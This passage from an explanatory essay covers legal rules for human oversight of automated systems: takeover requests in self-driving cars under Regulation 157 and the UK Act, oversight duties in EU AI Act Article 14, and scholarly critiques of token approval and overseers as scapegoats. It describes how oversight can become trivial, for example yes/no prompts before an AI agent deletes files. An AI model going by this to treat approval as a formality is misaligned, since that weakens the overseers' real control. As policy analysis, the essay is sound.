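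Regulation 157 treats roadworks as an unplanned event, so the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects them. That could still be two seconds before the cones, as it was for Asha. But the regulation also requires the car to deal with an imminent collision itself, braking hard if necessary, so Asha's car could not just sound a chime and rely on her to avoid the crash. If Ben kept on with his message and never took over, his car would have to stop by itself. The regulation sets conditions for approving a car, while national law determines blame and compensation.

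The UK Act calls the person who may have to take over the "user-in-charge". While an authorised car is driving itself, she generally cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how it drives. The company behind the car, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how it drives. The user keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If the car asks her to take over, her immunity lasts until she takes control or the time for responding runs out.

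Asha would not face prosecution for the crash under the UK Act, because two seconds was not enough time for her to respond. The Act does not set a minimum number of seconds. Officials can therefore consider the evidence that takeover times vary with the driver and the situation, but the protection depends on how strictly they judge each car. The injured worker would not need to prove that anyone was to blame, because under an earlier British law from 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against the manufacturer.

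A driver like McGee would get no immunity under the UK Act, because a Level 2 system doesn't qualify as self-driving. But the Act makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. The rule targets the kind of expectations the plaintiffs in Miami said Tesla had created.

Article 14 covers a much wider range of machines in less detail. It applies to AI systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Most coding agents are outside it, and cars fall mainly under separate vehicle rules. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes enabling them to interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary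 competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, the National Law Review reported in July in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The law sets two new dates, the later one for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) criticised the draft of Article 14 for requiring effective oversight while giving little guidance on how to achieve it. The final text still leaves most of this to technical standards and the companies concerned. Making overseers aware of automation bias is also a modest aim, since they can know about the bias and still give in to approval fatigue.

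Laux also points out that letting people override a machine isn't always safer. Some aircraft manufacturers let the flight system overrule the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot overrule the system. The European Parliament wanted Article 14 to say that overseers should not intervene where this would increase the risk, but the final version does not include that exception.

### Whether the law makes scapegoats of overseers

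In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that British and European law treats human involvement too simply. They distinguish three arrangements by what the person can change. In trivial monitoring, the person can only stop the machine or let it finish. In endpoint action, the machine does its work and then leaves her one real choice. In involved interaction, the two pass the task back and forth, and her answers affect what the machine does next.

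A route planner might display one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer her several to choose from, or ask about her plans and preferences as it works. When an AI agent asks its user to answer "yes" or "no" before a deletion, the user's role is close to trivial monitoring. If an organisation can meet a legal requirement for human oversight this way, it may gain a person to blame without gaining much safety.

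EU data protection law already creates a similar incentive. It gives people rights against decisions made solely by automated means, so a company might avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision without examining it. Laux describes how European data protection authorities have responded that human oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture.

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human oversight into five groups, according to whether the fault lies in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, or outside pressures such as unreasonable workplace demands. Only one group concerns the overseer's own failings. An investigator who asks only why the overseer didn't stop the machine will tend to miss the other four, and the overseer may become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

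The argument is mainly conceptual and does not show how often courts or employers treat overseers unfairly. The bank experiments give some reason for concern, because people held an employee more responsible merely for being paired with an AI system. In the Tesla case, however, the jury did not hold the driver solely responsible. Even trivial monitoring can be valuable if the person has time to recognise the danger, as someone beside an emergency stop button often does.

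There are good reasons to keep a named person answerable. A machine cannot explain itself to a bereaved family or lose its licence. If nobody in particular is in charge, each person involved can assume that someone else is checking, and the victim may have nobody to ask for an explanation. Someone who knows she will have to account for a decision also has a reason to take care over it and to refuse work she can't do properly. The person nearest to the machine is also sometimes best able to prevent harm. Both sides in the Tesla case agreed that McGee was better able than the company to avoid the crash in its last five seconds.

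These reasons support naming someone, but not necessarily the person operating the machine. Whoever is answerable has to explain what happened, but may still have a good excuse. Chiodo and colleagues also point out that the more often a person and a machine exchange work, the easier it is to see how they reached a result, but the harder it is to attribute the result to either of them. That difficulty remains no matter who is named.

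Laux would rely less on any single overseer. He distinguishes people who can influence a decision as it is made from those who review it afterwards, and suggests that institutions plan for both to be fallible. His proposals include having overseers justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide some matters together.

An office that uses an AI agent could apply the same idea by naming a different person for each thing that can go wrong. The worker would be responsible for reading the agent's requests, her manager for how many she receives and how long she has to read them, and someone at the supplier for whether each request lists the files the agent would delete.
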